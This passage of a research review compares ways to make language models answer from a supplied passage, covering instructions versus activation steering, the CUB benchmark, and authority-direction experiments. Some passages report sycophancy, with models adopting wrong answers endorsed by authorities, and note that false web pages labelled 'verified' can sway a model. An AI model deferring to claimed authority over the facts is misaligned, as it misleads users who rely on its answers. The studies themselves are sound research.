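On BaseFakepedia, the best instruction and the full steering method were practically tied for two models. Steering flipped two more passages than the instruction on Llama and three fewer on Gemma. Steering was clearly better on Mistral, where it flipped 243 passages and the best instruction flipped 175.

On CUB NQ, the best instruction beat steering by 26 points on Llama and 8 on Gemma. Steering was again ahead on Mistral, by 12.5 points, but that is a difference of only seven passages out of 56.

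Ho and colleagues' own method appends a string of 20 tokens, found by automatic search, to the passage. It flipped 98–100% of answers on BaseFakepedia and 88–95% on CUB NQ.

Context-aware decoding did much worse than the worst instruction on BaseFakepedia. When a model rejects a passage, this method may boost the words the model would use to object. That would explain why it did so little here, although it raised an older model, LLaMA 30B, from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap in Shi and colleagues' tests. Its higher scores on CUB NQ overstate how well it worked, because a fifth to a quarter of the successes were garbled text that contained the passage's answer.

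Instructions and steering both did worse on CUB NQ than on BaseFakepedia. One reason is that many CUB NQ passages still contain the true answer. In one passage, Lady Macbeth replaced Banquo in the first sentence, but later sentences still say that Macbeth has Banquo murdered. Answering "Banquo" counts as a failure, although that answer is also in the passage. When Ho and colleagues separated these cases, the best instruction for Gemma flipped 76.8% of the passages without the true answer and 37.0% of those with it. For Llama, the figures were 85.2% and 60.8%.

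### What the vector adds to its prompt

The knob prompt consists of a system message telling the model to consider the context and answer with one word, and a line after the passage telling it to consider only the context. On BaseFakepedia, this text alone produced 90% of steering's flips on Llama and 92% on Gemma, but only 54% on Mistral. A reader who saw only the full method's scores could easily credit the vector with most of the effect on all three models.

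However, a vector can add little when the prompt already works. The vector still removed most of the remaining failures on every model, cutting them from 32 to 8 on Llama, from 123 to 11 on Mistral and from 18 to 4 on Gemma. It was much weaker on CUB NQ, where it raised Llama's flips only from 71 to 72 of 152 passages and added 25 points for Mistral and 10 for Gemma.

The comparison doesn't show what the vector would do without the instruction, because Ho and colleagues kept the line about considering only the context when they steered a model. Minder and colleagues left it out. For Llama and Gemma, the vector might have flipped most of the same passages without that line, in which case the vector and the instruction would largely be substitutes. Ho and colleagues also didn't add the vector to the best of the ten instructions, which an operator with access to the activations would naturally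 do.

### Who had the advantage

Ho and colleagues picked the best instruction after seeing how all ten scored on the test passages. For CUB NQ, they picked from 20, because they tried each instruction in two formats. This favours instructions that scored well partly by luck. Luck probably matters little for Gemma on BaseFakepedia, where the best instruction succeeded on 179 of 180 passages. It could matter for Mistral on CUB NQ, where a score based on 56 passages has a standard error of more than six points.

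Steering has a greater advantage over a single untested instruction, which may be a bad one. It beat the worst instruction by 29 to 56 points in all six comparisons. The fair way to choose an instruction is to test the wordings on a separate set of passages, much as Hagström and colleagues chose settings on validation data. An operator who does this with Llama or Gemma can probably match steering without access to the activations.

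Steering had a different advantage on BaseFakepedia, because Minder and colleagues learned their directions from passages in that dataset and chose the steering strength for Llama on a validation set. The test may even include passages they trained on. Ho and colleagues then applied the vector to CUB NQ without refitting it or changing its strength. A direction learned on text similar to CUB NQ might have closed some of the gap with the best instruction there.

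Ho and colleagues also chose the weight for context-aware decoding on the test passages, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain its result. They settled on 2, twice the value that Shi and colleagues used for knowledge conflicts.

All the passages in this comparison contradict something true. Ho and colleagues did not test a correct passage against an outdated belief, which is the case that matters most for retrieval. When the models had no competing belief, they adopted the passage's claim at least 94% of the time, even without any instruction.

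### Follow-up questions

An instruction can change a model's answer to one question without changing its answers to related ones. Ho and colleagues took 20 passages for each model and asked questions that combine the false fact in the passage with something the model already knows. For example, if the BBC develops macOS, the developer's home country is the United Kingdom. Even with the instruction that did best on these questions, Llama gave the answer implied by the passage in only 55.1% of cases, Mistral in 46.3% and Gemma in 43.9%. On the macOS passage, Gemma still answered that the developer was founded in 1976 and is based in the United States, in the Pacific time zone, all of which is true of Apple.

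The effect can also fade when a user repeats the question. Ho and colleagues asked it twice more in the same conversation, without repeating the passage or the instruction, on items where the instruction and their own method had both worked the first time. Llama gave the passage's answer again in 81.2% of cases on the second asking and 97.1% on the third, compared with 77.6% and 73.3% for Mistral and 51.8% and 67.6% for Gemma. Gemma had the highest flip rate under an instruction, but it was also the most likely to abandon the answer when asked again.

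## Seven methods compared on eleven models

Every passage in the tests by Ho and colleagues stated an answer the model could adopt. A search can also return passages that don't answer the question, and a method that makes a model follow its context may make it follow those too. Hagström and colleagues built CUB, the Context Utilisation Benchmark, to measure how such methods affect a model's use of both kinds of passage.

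The first version, which Hagström and colleagues posted in May 2025, covered nine models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Cohere's Command A, and the base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The version published in July 2026 added GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

### Three datasets and three kinds of passage

In CUB, a gold passage supports the correct answer, a conflicting passage is relevant but supports a different answer, and an irrelevant passage has no bearing on the question. The simplest dataset, CounterFact, uses single sentences. These are the three versions of one item, in which the model has to complete "The White Stripes originated in":

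| Kind | Passage | Answer that scores a point |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The White Stripes originated in Detroit. | Detroit |
| Conflicting | The White Stripes originated in Bristol. | Bristol |
| Irrelevant | Tsubasa: Reservoir Chronicle was created in Denmark. | Whatever the model answers without a passage (here, Detroit) |

The second dataset comes from Natural Questions. Its conflicting passages replace the right answer with a plausible wrong one proposed by a language model. One gold passage says that the television series *The Crossing* was filmed in British Columbia, and its conflicting version says New York City. The irrelevant passage is the paragraph from the same Wikipedia page that best matches the question without answering it. For *The Crossing*, this is a table of cast and crew, which is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a sentence about Denmark.

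The third dataset, DRUID, pairs real claims from fact-checking websites with text from web searches. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) created it in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* because they thought synthetic passages exaggerated features that are rare in retrieved text. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's memory conflicted with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, but with only 58% of those in DRUID.

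A model has to label each DRUID claim "True", "False" or "None", where "None" means it can't tell. One claim is that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer. The gold passage says vaccination reduces the risk, so the expected label is "False". The conflicting passage describes a study of how poverty might affect progress towards eliminating the disease. This doesn't settle the claim, so the expected label is "None".

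Like this one, most of DRUID's conflicting passages (2,077 of 2,479, or 84%) have insufficient evidence. To score well on them, a model mainly has to abstain, whereas to score well on CounterFact's conflicts it has to repeat something false. The two datasets therefore differ in the behaviour they test as well as in how realistic their passages are.

### What counts as ignoring a passage

The main score is binary. With a gold or conflicting passage, a model gets a point for giving the passage's answer. With an irrelevant passage, it gets a point for giving the same answer it gave without a passage, even if that answer was wrong.

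This rule can penalize correct answers. After reading the sentence about Denmark, Qwen2.5 7B changed its answer from "Detroit" to "Michigan", which is also correct, and scored zero. On the irrelevant Natural Questions passages, the same model answered correctly 39.0% of the time but kept its original answer only 25.3% of the time. At least 13.7% of its responses were therefore correct answers that scored zero.

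Some of the passages labelled irrelevant may be relevant. For example, the passage paired with a question about what weapon the grim reaper carries consists only of the heading "Scythe", which is the answer. Hagström and colleagues found that 244 of the passages labelled irrelevant in the Natural Questions set (14%) led at least five of the nine original models to switch to the correct answer.

The rule also penalizes models for abstaining. One DRUID item pairs a quotation attributed to Aristotle with a passage about his theory of weakness of will. Qwen2.5 7B labelled the quotation "False" without the passage and "None" with it, and "None" scored zero. "None" would be the better response for a chatbot that should answer only from its documents.

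*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how much the two standards can differ. Fasolino told a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the context and otherwise reply "Not enough information". Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. Without passages, and with an instruction to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly. The experiment had only 37 distinct questions. This model would score close to zero on CUB's irrelevant passages, even though it followed its prompt.

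### Preparing the methods

CUB compares seven methods with an unmodified model:

- **Prompting** uses a reworded prompt. Hagström and colleagues tried up to 12 prompts for each dataset, about half written by people and half by language models, and chose one for each model on validation data.
- **The multi-agent scheme** also relies on prompts. The model first judges whether the passage is relevant. If not, it answers from memory. If so, it answers from the passage, checks its answer against the passage and revises it if necessary. This takes up to four calls to the model.
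- **Fine-tuning** trains the model to use relevant passages and to answer from memory when a passage is irrelevant or missing.
- **COIECD and ACD** are forms of contrastive decoding. ACD is designed for retrieved text that may be irrelevant.
- **PH3** switches off attention heads, either to favour the context or to favour memory. CUB counts these as two methods.

Only prompting ran on all eleven models. The multi-agent scheme needs a model that follows instructions, and the other methods need access to the model's internals or its full output probabilities. PH3 ran on six models, none larger than 7 billion parameters.

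The validation step selected the settings with the best average score over all three kinds of passage. For COIECD, it selected settings that made the method ignore every passage, because the perfect score on irrelevant passages outweighed the losses on the other two kinds. Hagström and colleagues therefore tuned COIECD on gold passages only.

### Large gains on one-sentence conflicts

The table shows how much each method changed the score, in percentage points, averaged over the models it was tested on. It leaves out DRUID's irrelevant passages. Every published score for those is a multiple of one seventeenth, so the test set probably contains only 17 of them.

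| Method | Models | CounterFact: conflicting | CounterFact: irrelevant | Natural Questions: conflicting | Natural Questions: irrelevant | DRUID: conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 11 | +51 | −5 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | 6 | +4 | +24 | −8 | +23 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | +22 | +1 | +2 | +6 | −19 |
| PH3, towards context | 6 | +35 | −34 | −1 | −1 | +8 |
| PH3, towards memory | 6 | −19 | 0 | −9 | 0 | −1 |
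| COIECD | 8 | −4 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACD | 8 | −36 | +10 | −5 | +17 | −2 |

Hagström and colleagues write that prompting, PH3 and fine-tuning all raised scores on CounterFact's conflicts to 100%. In their detailed results, only prompting came close to this, scoring between 93% and 100% on every model. PH3 scored 84% or more on five models but only 42.5% on the instruction-tuned Qwen 1.5B. Fine-tuning scored about 90% on four of its eight models but 18.0% on the instruction-tuned Qwen 32B.

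None of the three made a comparable gain on the other datasets. Prompting's average change on conflicting passages was close to zero on both datasets, but the change varied widely between models. On DRUID, the chosen prompt raised GPT-4.1's score from 47.0% to 60.7% and lowered Qwen 7B's from 23.6% to 13.8%. Choosing a prompt on validation data didn't guarantee an improvement. GPT-4.1 mini's prompt for DRUID did worse than the default on all three kinds of passage in the test.

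Fine-tuning did much worse on DRUID's conflicts than using no method. It lowered the instruction-tuned Qwen 7B's score on them from 57.1% to 13.2%, while raising its score on gold passages from 87.8% to 96.4%. The training probably made the model more likely to label a claim "True" or "False" when "None" was the right label for the evidence.

### Why the gains did not carry over

The default prompt explains part of this. For CounterFact, it contained only the sentence to complete, plus a short request for the next word if the model was instruction-tuned. For Natural Questions and DRUID, it included an instruction and two worked examples. A method tested on CounterFact could therefore improve results by making up for a poor prompt. Hagström and colleagues suggest this, and ask whether some methods would still help if the prompt were adequate.

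On Natural Questions, the default prompt was also the best candidate for Pythia, Command A and the instruction-tuned Qwen 32B. On DRUID, the same was true for the two smaller instruction-tuned Qwen models. In these five cases, prompting was the same as using the unmodified model, so its gain was necessarily zero.

Memory also interfered less on Natural Questions than on CounterFact. A model that fails to follow conflicting passages because of its memory should do much better on gold passages, which agree with the facts. On CounterFact, the six models that ran PH3 averaged 99% on gold passages and 50% on conflicting ones. On Natural Questions, they averaged 60% and 53%. Most of the failures on Natural Questions therefore had little to do with memory. The models often failed to give the passage's answer even when it was correct, and weakening their memory wouldn't fix that.

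This explanation doesn't fit GPT-4.1, which scored 84.2% on gold passages and 54.2% on conflicting ones. It had plenty of room to improve, yet its chosen prompt lowered its score on conflicting passages to 49.2%. The same prompt raised its score on irrelevant passages from 52.2% to 56.0%. The prompt was selected for its average score over all passages, so one chosen only for following the context might have done better on conflicting passages.

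PH3 had a further advantage on CounterFact, because Hagström and colleagues used examples from it to identify the memory and context heads. They then tuned which of these heads to remove for each dataset. On CounterFact, removing memory heads worked best for making five of the six models favour the context, as expected. But removing heads identified as context heads worked best for three models on Natural Questions and four on DRUID. The effects on Natural Questions were so small that the choice there could be noise. Still, the results fit Li, Chen and Tong's finding that a head can favour one source in a short passage and the other in a longer one.

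A test can mislead when it combines a very short false passage with a prompt that doesn't tell the model what to do with it. Planted false facts alone don't cause the problem, since the conflicting Natural Questions passages also contain them. Lou and colleagues compared steering methods on longer passages but also gave no instruction, so some of the gains they report might disappear with a better prompt. Anand and colleagues' results are less open to this objection because their base prompt already told the model to answer from the context.

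### Following relevant passages and ignoring irrelevant ones

A study that tests only counterfactual passages also can't detect harm on irrelevant ones. On CounterFact, PH3 raised scores by 35 points on conflicting passages but lowered them by 34 on irrelevant ones. In the most extreme case, Qwen 7B's score rose from 36.0% to 96.3% on conflicting passages and fell from 79.0% to 16.7% on irrelevant ones.

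ACD had the opposite effect, raising scores on irrelevant passages and lowering them on conflicting ones. PH3 towards memory also lowered scores on conflicting passages, but it didn't improve them on irrelevant ones. Weakening a model's use of context evidently doesn't make it better at telling which passages to ignore.

PH3 and prompting were tested on the same six smaller models, which allows a direct comparison between changing a model's internals and changing its prompt. The table gives average scores in per cent, with PH3 set to favour the context.

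| Passages | No method | Prompting | PH3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, conflicting | 50 | 97 | 85 |
| CounterFact, irrelevant | 84 | 74 | 50 |
| Natural Questions, conflicting | 53 | 55 | 52 |
| Natural Questions, irrelevant | 23 | 25 | 21 |
| DRUID, gold | 79 | 80 | 77 |
| DRUID, conflicting | 30 | 26 | 38 |

Prompting did better than PH3 on everything except DRUID's conflicting passages. PH3's lead there comes mainly from the base versions of Qwen 1.5B and 7B, which gained 29 and 27 points. But both models lost points on gold passages, so PH3 may simply have made them answer "None" more often.

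Prompting was steadier than activation steering, but it could still lower some scores. The prompt chosen for the instruction-tuned Qwen 7B on CounterFact raised the model's score on conflicting passages from 25.9% to 98.6% but lowered its score on irrelevant ones from 84.5% to 35.3%.

The multi-agent scheme was the best method for ignoring irrelevant passages, scoring nearly perfectly on CounterFact. However, its relevance check often rejected conflicting passages too. The instruction-tuned Qwen 7B marked 99% of CounterFact's gold passages as relevant, but only 11% of the conflicting ones. Models sometimes reasoned that a passage was false and therefore irrelevant, despite instructions not to judge its accuracy. GPT-4.1 made this mistake less often and marked 82% of the conflicting passages as relevant.

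An operator who cares about both kinds of passage can look for the combinations of model and method on the Pareto front. A combination is on the front if no other does at least as well on both kinds and better on one. These are the combinations on the front for conflicting and irrelevant passages, with scores in per cent:

| Dataset | Model | Method | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
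| CounterFact | Qwen2.5 32B, base | Prompting | 100.0 | 80.7 |
| CounterFact | Pythia 6.9B | Prompting | 99.6 | 86.1 |
| CounterFact | GPT-4.1 | Prompting | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| CounterFact | GPT-4.1 | Multi-agent | 63.4 | 100.0 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 32B, base | Fine-tuning | 69.2 | 46.3 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 32B, instruct | Multi-agent | 57.2 | 49.2 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 32B, base | ACD | 56.1 | 57.6 |
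| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | Multi-agent | 52.2 | 73.3 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4.1 | Multi-agent | 45.7 | 76.0 |

On CounterFact, GPT-4.1 with a suitable prompt nearly avoids the trade-off, scoring at least 94% on both kinds of passage. On Natural Questions, no combination of model and method reaches 60% on both. PH3 is not on the Pareto front for either dataset, partly because it was run only on the smaller models.

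The trade-off may be avoidable for methods that edit a model's internals. In *SCoNE*, Kim and Park (2026) looked for neurons in the feed-forward blocks that contribute strongly to correct answers and whose contribution varies from question to question. The second condition excludes neurons that respond equally to any retrieved text. They selected five neurons using 100 training questions and multiplied the corresponding weights by seven.

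They tested the edited Llama 3 8B with five retrieved documents per question and scored questions separately by whether any of the documents contained the answer. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 82.0% when a document contained the answer and from 4.4% to 6.8% when none did. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, it rose from 72.8% to 79.5% and from 15.2% to 19.6%, respectively. On a set of science questions, it rose by about four points when a document contained the answer and fell slightly when none did. PA-RAG, a fine-tuning method, gained more than the edited model on all three datasets when a document contained the answer, but lost accuracy when none did.

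Kim and Park count correct answers, whereas CUB counts unchanged answers, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Kim and Park also didn't compare the edit with a reworded prompt, and accuracy remained very low when the documents lacked the answer.

### Larger models and instruction tuning

Without any method, larger models generally did better on Natural Questions and DRUID. The average score over all three kinds of Natural Questions passage rose from 31.4% for GPT-2 XL to 63.5% for GPT-4.1. A method sometimes let a smaller model match a larger one. Fine-tuning brought the base version of Qwen 7B to 62.4%, slightly above the unmodified 32B version at 61.2%.

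This ranking reversed on CounterFact, where GPT-2 XL scored 92.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 73.7%. The difference comes from the conflicting sentences, which GPT-2 XL followed 96.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 25.7%. Hagström and colleagues think the artificial sentences confuse larger models. A stronger model may instead have learned more of the facts and, without an instruction to follow the context, reasonably correct a false one. GPT-4.1 followed 95.6% of the same sentences when suitably prompted to do so.

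Instruction tuning also had opposite effects on the two datasets. It reduced the share of CounterFact's conflicting sentences that Qwen 32B followed from 77.6% to 4.9%. On DRUID's conflicts, it raised the score from 19.8% to 43.2%, probably because tuned models are better at abstaining when the evidence is insufficient. Ranking models on CounterFact alone would therefore be a poor guide to how they handle retrieved text.

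Features of the passage mattered less than features of the model. On gold passages from Natural Questions, scores were only weakly related to the passage's length (a rank correlation of −0.23) or to the share of competing names and dates in it (−0.19). The answer's position also had little effect. But CUB's passages are short, averaging 46 characters in CounterFact, 700 in DRUID and 1,810 in Natural Questions, so these results may not hold for long documents.

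### Methods and models outside the benchmark

PH3 is the only method in CUB that changes a model's internal computation without training, and it removes heads instead of adding a vector. CUB therefore doesn't show whether ContextFocus, the knob or SpARE would have the same trade-off. The losses that Goyal and Daumé found with distractors suggest that some steering vectors would have it. The strength of a steering vector can be adjusted, so a fair test would need to try several strengths on all three kinds of passage.

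CUB also tests no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Such a model might check a passage's relevance without a separate multi-agent scheme, but it might also reject conflicting passages as false in the same way. Even the strongest model in the comparison, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025.

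## How words of authority change the model's choice from the inside

Rewording a prompt can change the answer only by changing the model's activations, so in principle a researcher can trace the effect of particular words through the model. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) does this for words that make a claim sound more or less trustworthy. One prompt says "The grass is definitely purple," and another says "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." Both then ask what colour the grass is. The claim is the same, so any difference in the answers comes from how it is presented.

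Across many such facts, Qwen2.5 7B followed the context 90% of the time with the high-authority wording and 14% of the time with the low-authority wording. Shih and colleagues took the model's answer to be the colour word, out of twelve, that it scored highest as the next token. This avoids the errors of a text search, but it would miss the objection if a model answered "purple" and then objected, as Gemma sometimes did in the experiments by Ho and colleagues.

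### Estimating the direction and adding it

The researchers estimated the authority direction from prompts in which the context agrees with the model's memory, such as a confident statement and a rumour that the grass is green. The correct answer is the same in both. On the purple prompts, the model is about to give different answers, so a comparison of activations would have mixed that difference with the effect of the words of authority. As in the usual steering recipe, the direction d at each layer is a difference between average activations at the last token, calculated as high authority minus low authority.

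They used 200 prompts of each kind. When they re-estimated the direction at one layer from ten random halves of the subjects, the estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, so the direction depends little on which facts they chose.

They then added a multiple of d to the model's activations on prompts in which context and memory conflict. At layer 21 of Qwen's 28 layers, adding four times d on the low-authority prompts raised the rate at which the model followed the context from 0.14 to 0.76. Subtracting three times d on the high-authority prompts lowered it from 0.90 to 0.06. A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect. The colour named in the context gained more than any other candidate in 76% of cases, so d wasn't just favouring one particular colour.

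These results show that the direction can control the choice, but not that the model normally uses it. The edit, 4d, was four times the average difference that the wording produced in the agreement prompts. Subtraction also pushed the high-authority prompts to 0.06, below the 0.14 that the rumour wording produced. The edited model was therefore probably in a state that neither wording would create.

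Two of the same researchers found a more extreme case on other tasks. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, examined vectors that made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural difference between prompts that demonstrated the task correctly and prompts that scrambled it. When they were shortened to the natural length, they had almost no effect.

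### Exchanging what the prompts themselves produce

Shih and colleagues next used only values that the prompts themselves produced. For each pair of conflict prompts, they measured how far each activation extends along the authority direction and swapped the two values. The edit works like Minder and colleagues' knob, except that each new value comes from the other prompt in the pair instead of a fixed setting. If the high-authority value is 7 and the low-authority value is 1, the low-authority prompt gets 7 and the high-authority prompt gets 1. If the average difference were also 6, steering at four times d would instead raise the low-authority value from 1 to 25, far above anything the prompts produced.

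This is stronger evidence about the unedited model because the exchange adds only what the other prompt already contained. If natural differences along this direction didn't affect the model's answers, exchanging them would leave the answers unchanged.

The researchers repeated the exchange at eight layers, from 10 to 24 in Qwen and Llama, because exchanging at only one layer had a smaller effect. A likely reason is that "definitely" or "unverified rumor" is still in the prompt after the edit, so attention heads in later layers can attend to it again and restore part of the original value.

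They summarize the effect as gap closure. Let p_H and p_L be the rates at which the model follows the context with high and low authority, and let p_H′ and p_L′ be the rates after the exchange. Then:

gap closure = [(p_L′ − p_L) + (p_H − p_H′)] / (p_H − p_L)

Gap closure is the rise in the low-authority rate plus the fall in the high-authority rate, divided by the original gap between them. Suppose the high-authority rate is 0.90 and the low-authority rate is 0.10, and the exchange changes them to 0.66 and 0.30. The gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.36, so the gap closure is (0.20 + 0.24) / 0.80, or 55%.

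At a gap closure of 100%, the two rates are equal. If the exchange transferred the whole effect of the wording, the rates would swap and the gap closure would be 200%. Shih and colleagues write that the exchange reproduces 30–68% of the shift caused by authority. Those figures add the effects of two edits, so the average edit reproduced half as much, or 15–34%.

The table gives gap closure in per cent. The last column is calculated from the ratios and control scores that they report.

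| Model | Authority direction | 95% interval | Random direction | Best realistic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68 | 61–75 | about 0 | about 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 48–64 | about 0 | about 19 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 30 | 25–37 | about 0 | about 14 |

A random direction is a weak control because activations hardly vary in most directions, so an exchange along a random one copies very little. The realistic controls are differences between pairs of real activations, with the authority component removed. Another control mixes the directions in which activations vary most. In Llama, the authority direction had only 1.2 times the effect of this last control, and in OLMo the two were barely distinguishable. The abstract's claim that matched controls reproduce almost none of the shift is therefore true of Qwen but not of the other two models, where much of the effect might come from exchanging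 any large component of the activation.

Even exchanging natural values can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions that combine two components. One differs between prompts but doesn't affect the output, while the other could affect the output but is normally inactive. Exchanging values along such a direction activates the second component and changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. The risk is probably greatest when researchers train a direction to change the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that directions trained this way often change the output more than copying the entire activation does, and that most of the excess comes from the training objective. Minder and colleagues trained their knob to change the answer, whereas the authority direction is a difference of averages. Shih and colleagues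 don't report the effect of copying the entire activation, which would show how much of the available effect their direction captures.

On 24 subjects held out of the estimation, one direction closed about 65% of the gap in Qwen, two closed 138% and four closed 167%. But sets of directions rebuilt with shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 attempts with two directions, and in 66 of 99 with four. The additional directions came from conflict prompts, so they may encode the answer the model is about to give instead of the authority of the claim.

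### Reusing a direction on another task

Shih and colleagues tested in Qwen whether one authority direction could serve every subject, which would save an operator work. They used questions about what objects are made of, whose answers don't overlap with those of the colour task. They swapped values between pairs of material prompts along a direction estimated from either task. The direction from the material task closed 57% of the gap, while the one from the colour task closed 9%, compared with 4% for the best of eight controls.

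The reverse test had a similar result. On colour questions, the colour direction closed 74% of the gap and the material direction 21%. The colour direction had an advantage here because the researchers estimated and tested it on the same subjects. But it still closed 65% of the gap on new subjects, which suggests that this advantage explains little of the difference.

The values along the direction transferred much better. When the researchers kept the material direction but inserted values measured on colour prompts, rescaled to fit the new task, they closed 68% of the gap. A version that broke the link between the values and authority closed only 8%. The edit was better at reducing the model's reliance on the context than at increasing it. The average probability of the context's answer fell from 60% to 35% on high-authority prompts and rose from 3% to 17% on low-authority ones.

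However, the inserted values seem to contain little more than a high or low setting. Without the rescaling, they closed 76% of the gap. Replacing each prompt's own value with the average for its level of authority closed 70% with colour averages and 77% with material averages. An operator could therefore probably use two fixed numbers per layer, much like the settings of Minder and colleagues' knob, but would need to estimate the direction again for a new task, which took 192 pairs of prompts about 48 objects in this case.

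This direction transfers less broadly than the general context direction that Lou and colleagues report, and other attempts to isolate authority have produced conflicting results about how general it is. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) built a vector from correct answers written in the style of an expert or a novice, without naming either. Subtracting it made models less likely to accept a wrong answer endorsed by a physician, so a vector built from style affected the response to a job title. They don't report a comparison with a random vector.

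Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that an averaged vector had almost no effect on medical multiple-choice questions. For each question, they subtracted the model's activation without a hint from its activation when the prompt included a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer. Adding a question's own difference reproduced 63–82% of the changed answers, but adding the average over all questions changed at most 7%, no better than a random vector. They conclude that the authority signal is specific to each question. But each difference also contains the letter of the endorsed answer, which averaging would largely cancel, so the vectors for individual questions may have worked because they supplied that letter. Estimating the direction from prompts that agree with the model's memory, as Shih and colleagues did, avoids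 much of this problem.

### When authority is readable but edits do nothing

Shih and colleagues' last experiment used two sets of facts, one about states and one about countries. They took an authority direction from one set and tested how well it distinguished high- from low-authority prompts in the other. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-authority prompt has a higher value along the direction than a randomly chosen low-authority one. The direction scored between 0.995 and 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

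The wording also affected the answers, with a gap between the two levels of authority of 0.454 for countries and 0.492 for states. But exchanging values along the borrowed direction at a single layer had almost no effect, at most 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states at any of Qwen's 28 layers.

Other experiments have also found that a representation can sometimes be read from a model's activations but not used to change its behaviour. In a safety-critical task, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a classifier identified hazardous cases from a Qwen model's activations with an AUROC of 98.2%, but steering the related sparse features corrected none of the model's errors. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives a possible explanation. Removing features that only the classifier used changed its reading but not the model's behaviour, while removing features that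 both used changed the model's output. A classifier can use any trace of authority left in the activations, even one that later layers don't use.

For states and countries, though, the model may still use its representation of authority. The edits used a direction estimated from the other set of facts and changed only one layer at a time. In the other experiments, directions from a different set of facts worked less well, and the main results needed exchanges at eight layers. The model may also spread the information over several places. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found that a classifier could identify the task demonstrated in a prompt with 100% accuracy, but editing any single position never transferred the task. Transferring it required changing nearly all the positions together. An exchange at several layers, along a direction estimated from the same set of facts, would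 be a fairer test of whether the model uses the information the classifier detects.

Near-perfect readability is therefore a poor reason to expect a vector to work. An operator needs to test how the vector affects answers on the task where they will use it.

### Which words carry authority

Shih and colleagues tried five kinds of contrast. The first was between "definitely" and "unverified rumor", and the others varied the credibility of the source, the evidence cited, how many people agree, and the speaker's confidence. In both Qwen and Llama, directions estimated from the first four contrasts also worked on one another's prompts, as long as the questions were still about colours. But replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed how often Qwen followed the context by only about one percentage point, and the direction estimated from this confidence contrast had little effect on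 any of the prompts.

Expressions of certainty have more influence when the model has no fact to recall. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models on moral judgements, debate questions and choices between two responses, none of which had an established right answer. Agreement generally rose with the certainty of the user's wording. When the wording expressed low certainty, Mistral Large 3 gave a particular verdict on a moral dispute about 1.9 times as often when told to give it as when told to give the opposite. With high certainty, the ratio was about 4.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on the debate questions, where it moved away from the positions of confident users.

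The effect of authority may also depend on whether the user or someone else has it. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), users described themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts before giving a wrong answer. The claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points in each of seven models. But Mammen and colleagues found large effects when the prompt attributed a wrong answer to someone else. On medical questions, a first-year student's endorsement of the wrong answer lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model by 1.9 points, while a board-certified physician's lowered it by 35.6 points.

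Credible sources still influence current models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions with a false claim attached. The models adopted the claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible source than when it presented the claim as the user's belief. The better the source's stated record of accuracy, the more often they adopted it. System prompts that told the models to resist users' opinions also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, so an operator who adds such a prompt may make a chatbot less faithful to its documents.

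The text around the claim can weaken the effect of these words. In the state and country experiment, Shih and colleagues added redundant statements that identified each entity with itself and told the model to output each candidate answer unchanged. The gap between high and low authority shrank from 0.454 to 0.120 for countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 for states. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect, so the content of the additions was probably not the cause. The claim's position also matters. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that five models deferred up to 9.9 points more to an authority's wrong claim when it came after the question than when it came before.

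An operator who wants a model to follow a trusted passage should name a credible source or cite evidence before adding expressions of confidence. The operator should also test the wording in a prompt as long as the real ones, because a gain seen in a one-sentence test may mostly disappear among several retrieved documents. These words also work whether or not the claim is true. If the documents come from the open web, someone can label a false page as verified, and removing such labels before the model reads them may be safer than adding more.

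## Whether steering reproduces what a prompt does

Shih and colleagues reproduced only part of the effect of a few words of authority by exchanging values along one direction. A full instruction may be harder to reproduce because it can specify what to do as well as how far to trust a source. Most researchers who compared steering with instructions tested style, persona or the concepts a model mentions. They did not measure whether the model answered from a supplied passage, so their results are only indirect evidence about context faithfulness.

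### Prompting as the baseline to beat

The result that made prompting the baseline to beat came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*. Their benchmark tests whether a method can make a model work a chosen concept into its answers, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asks. Another language model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

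score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

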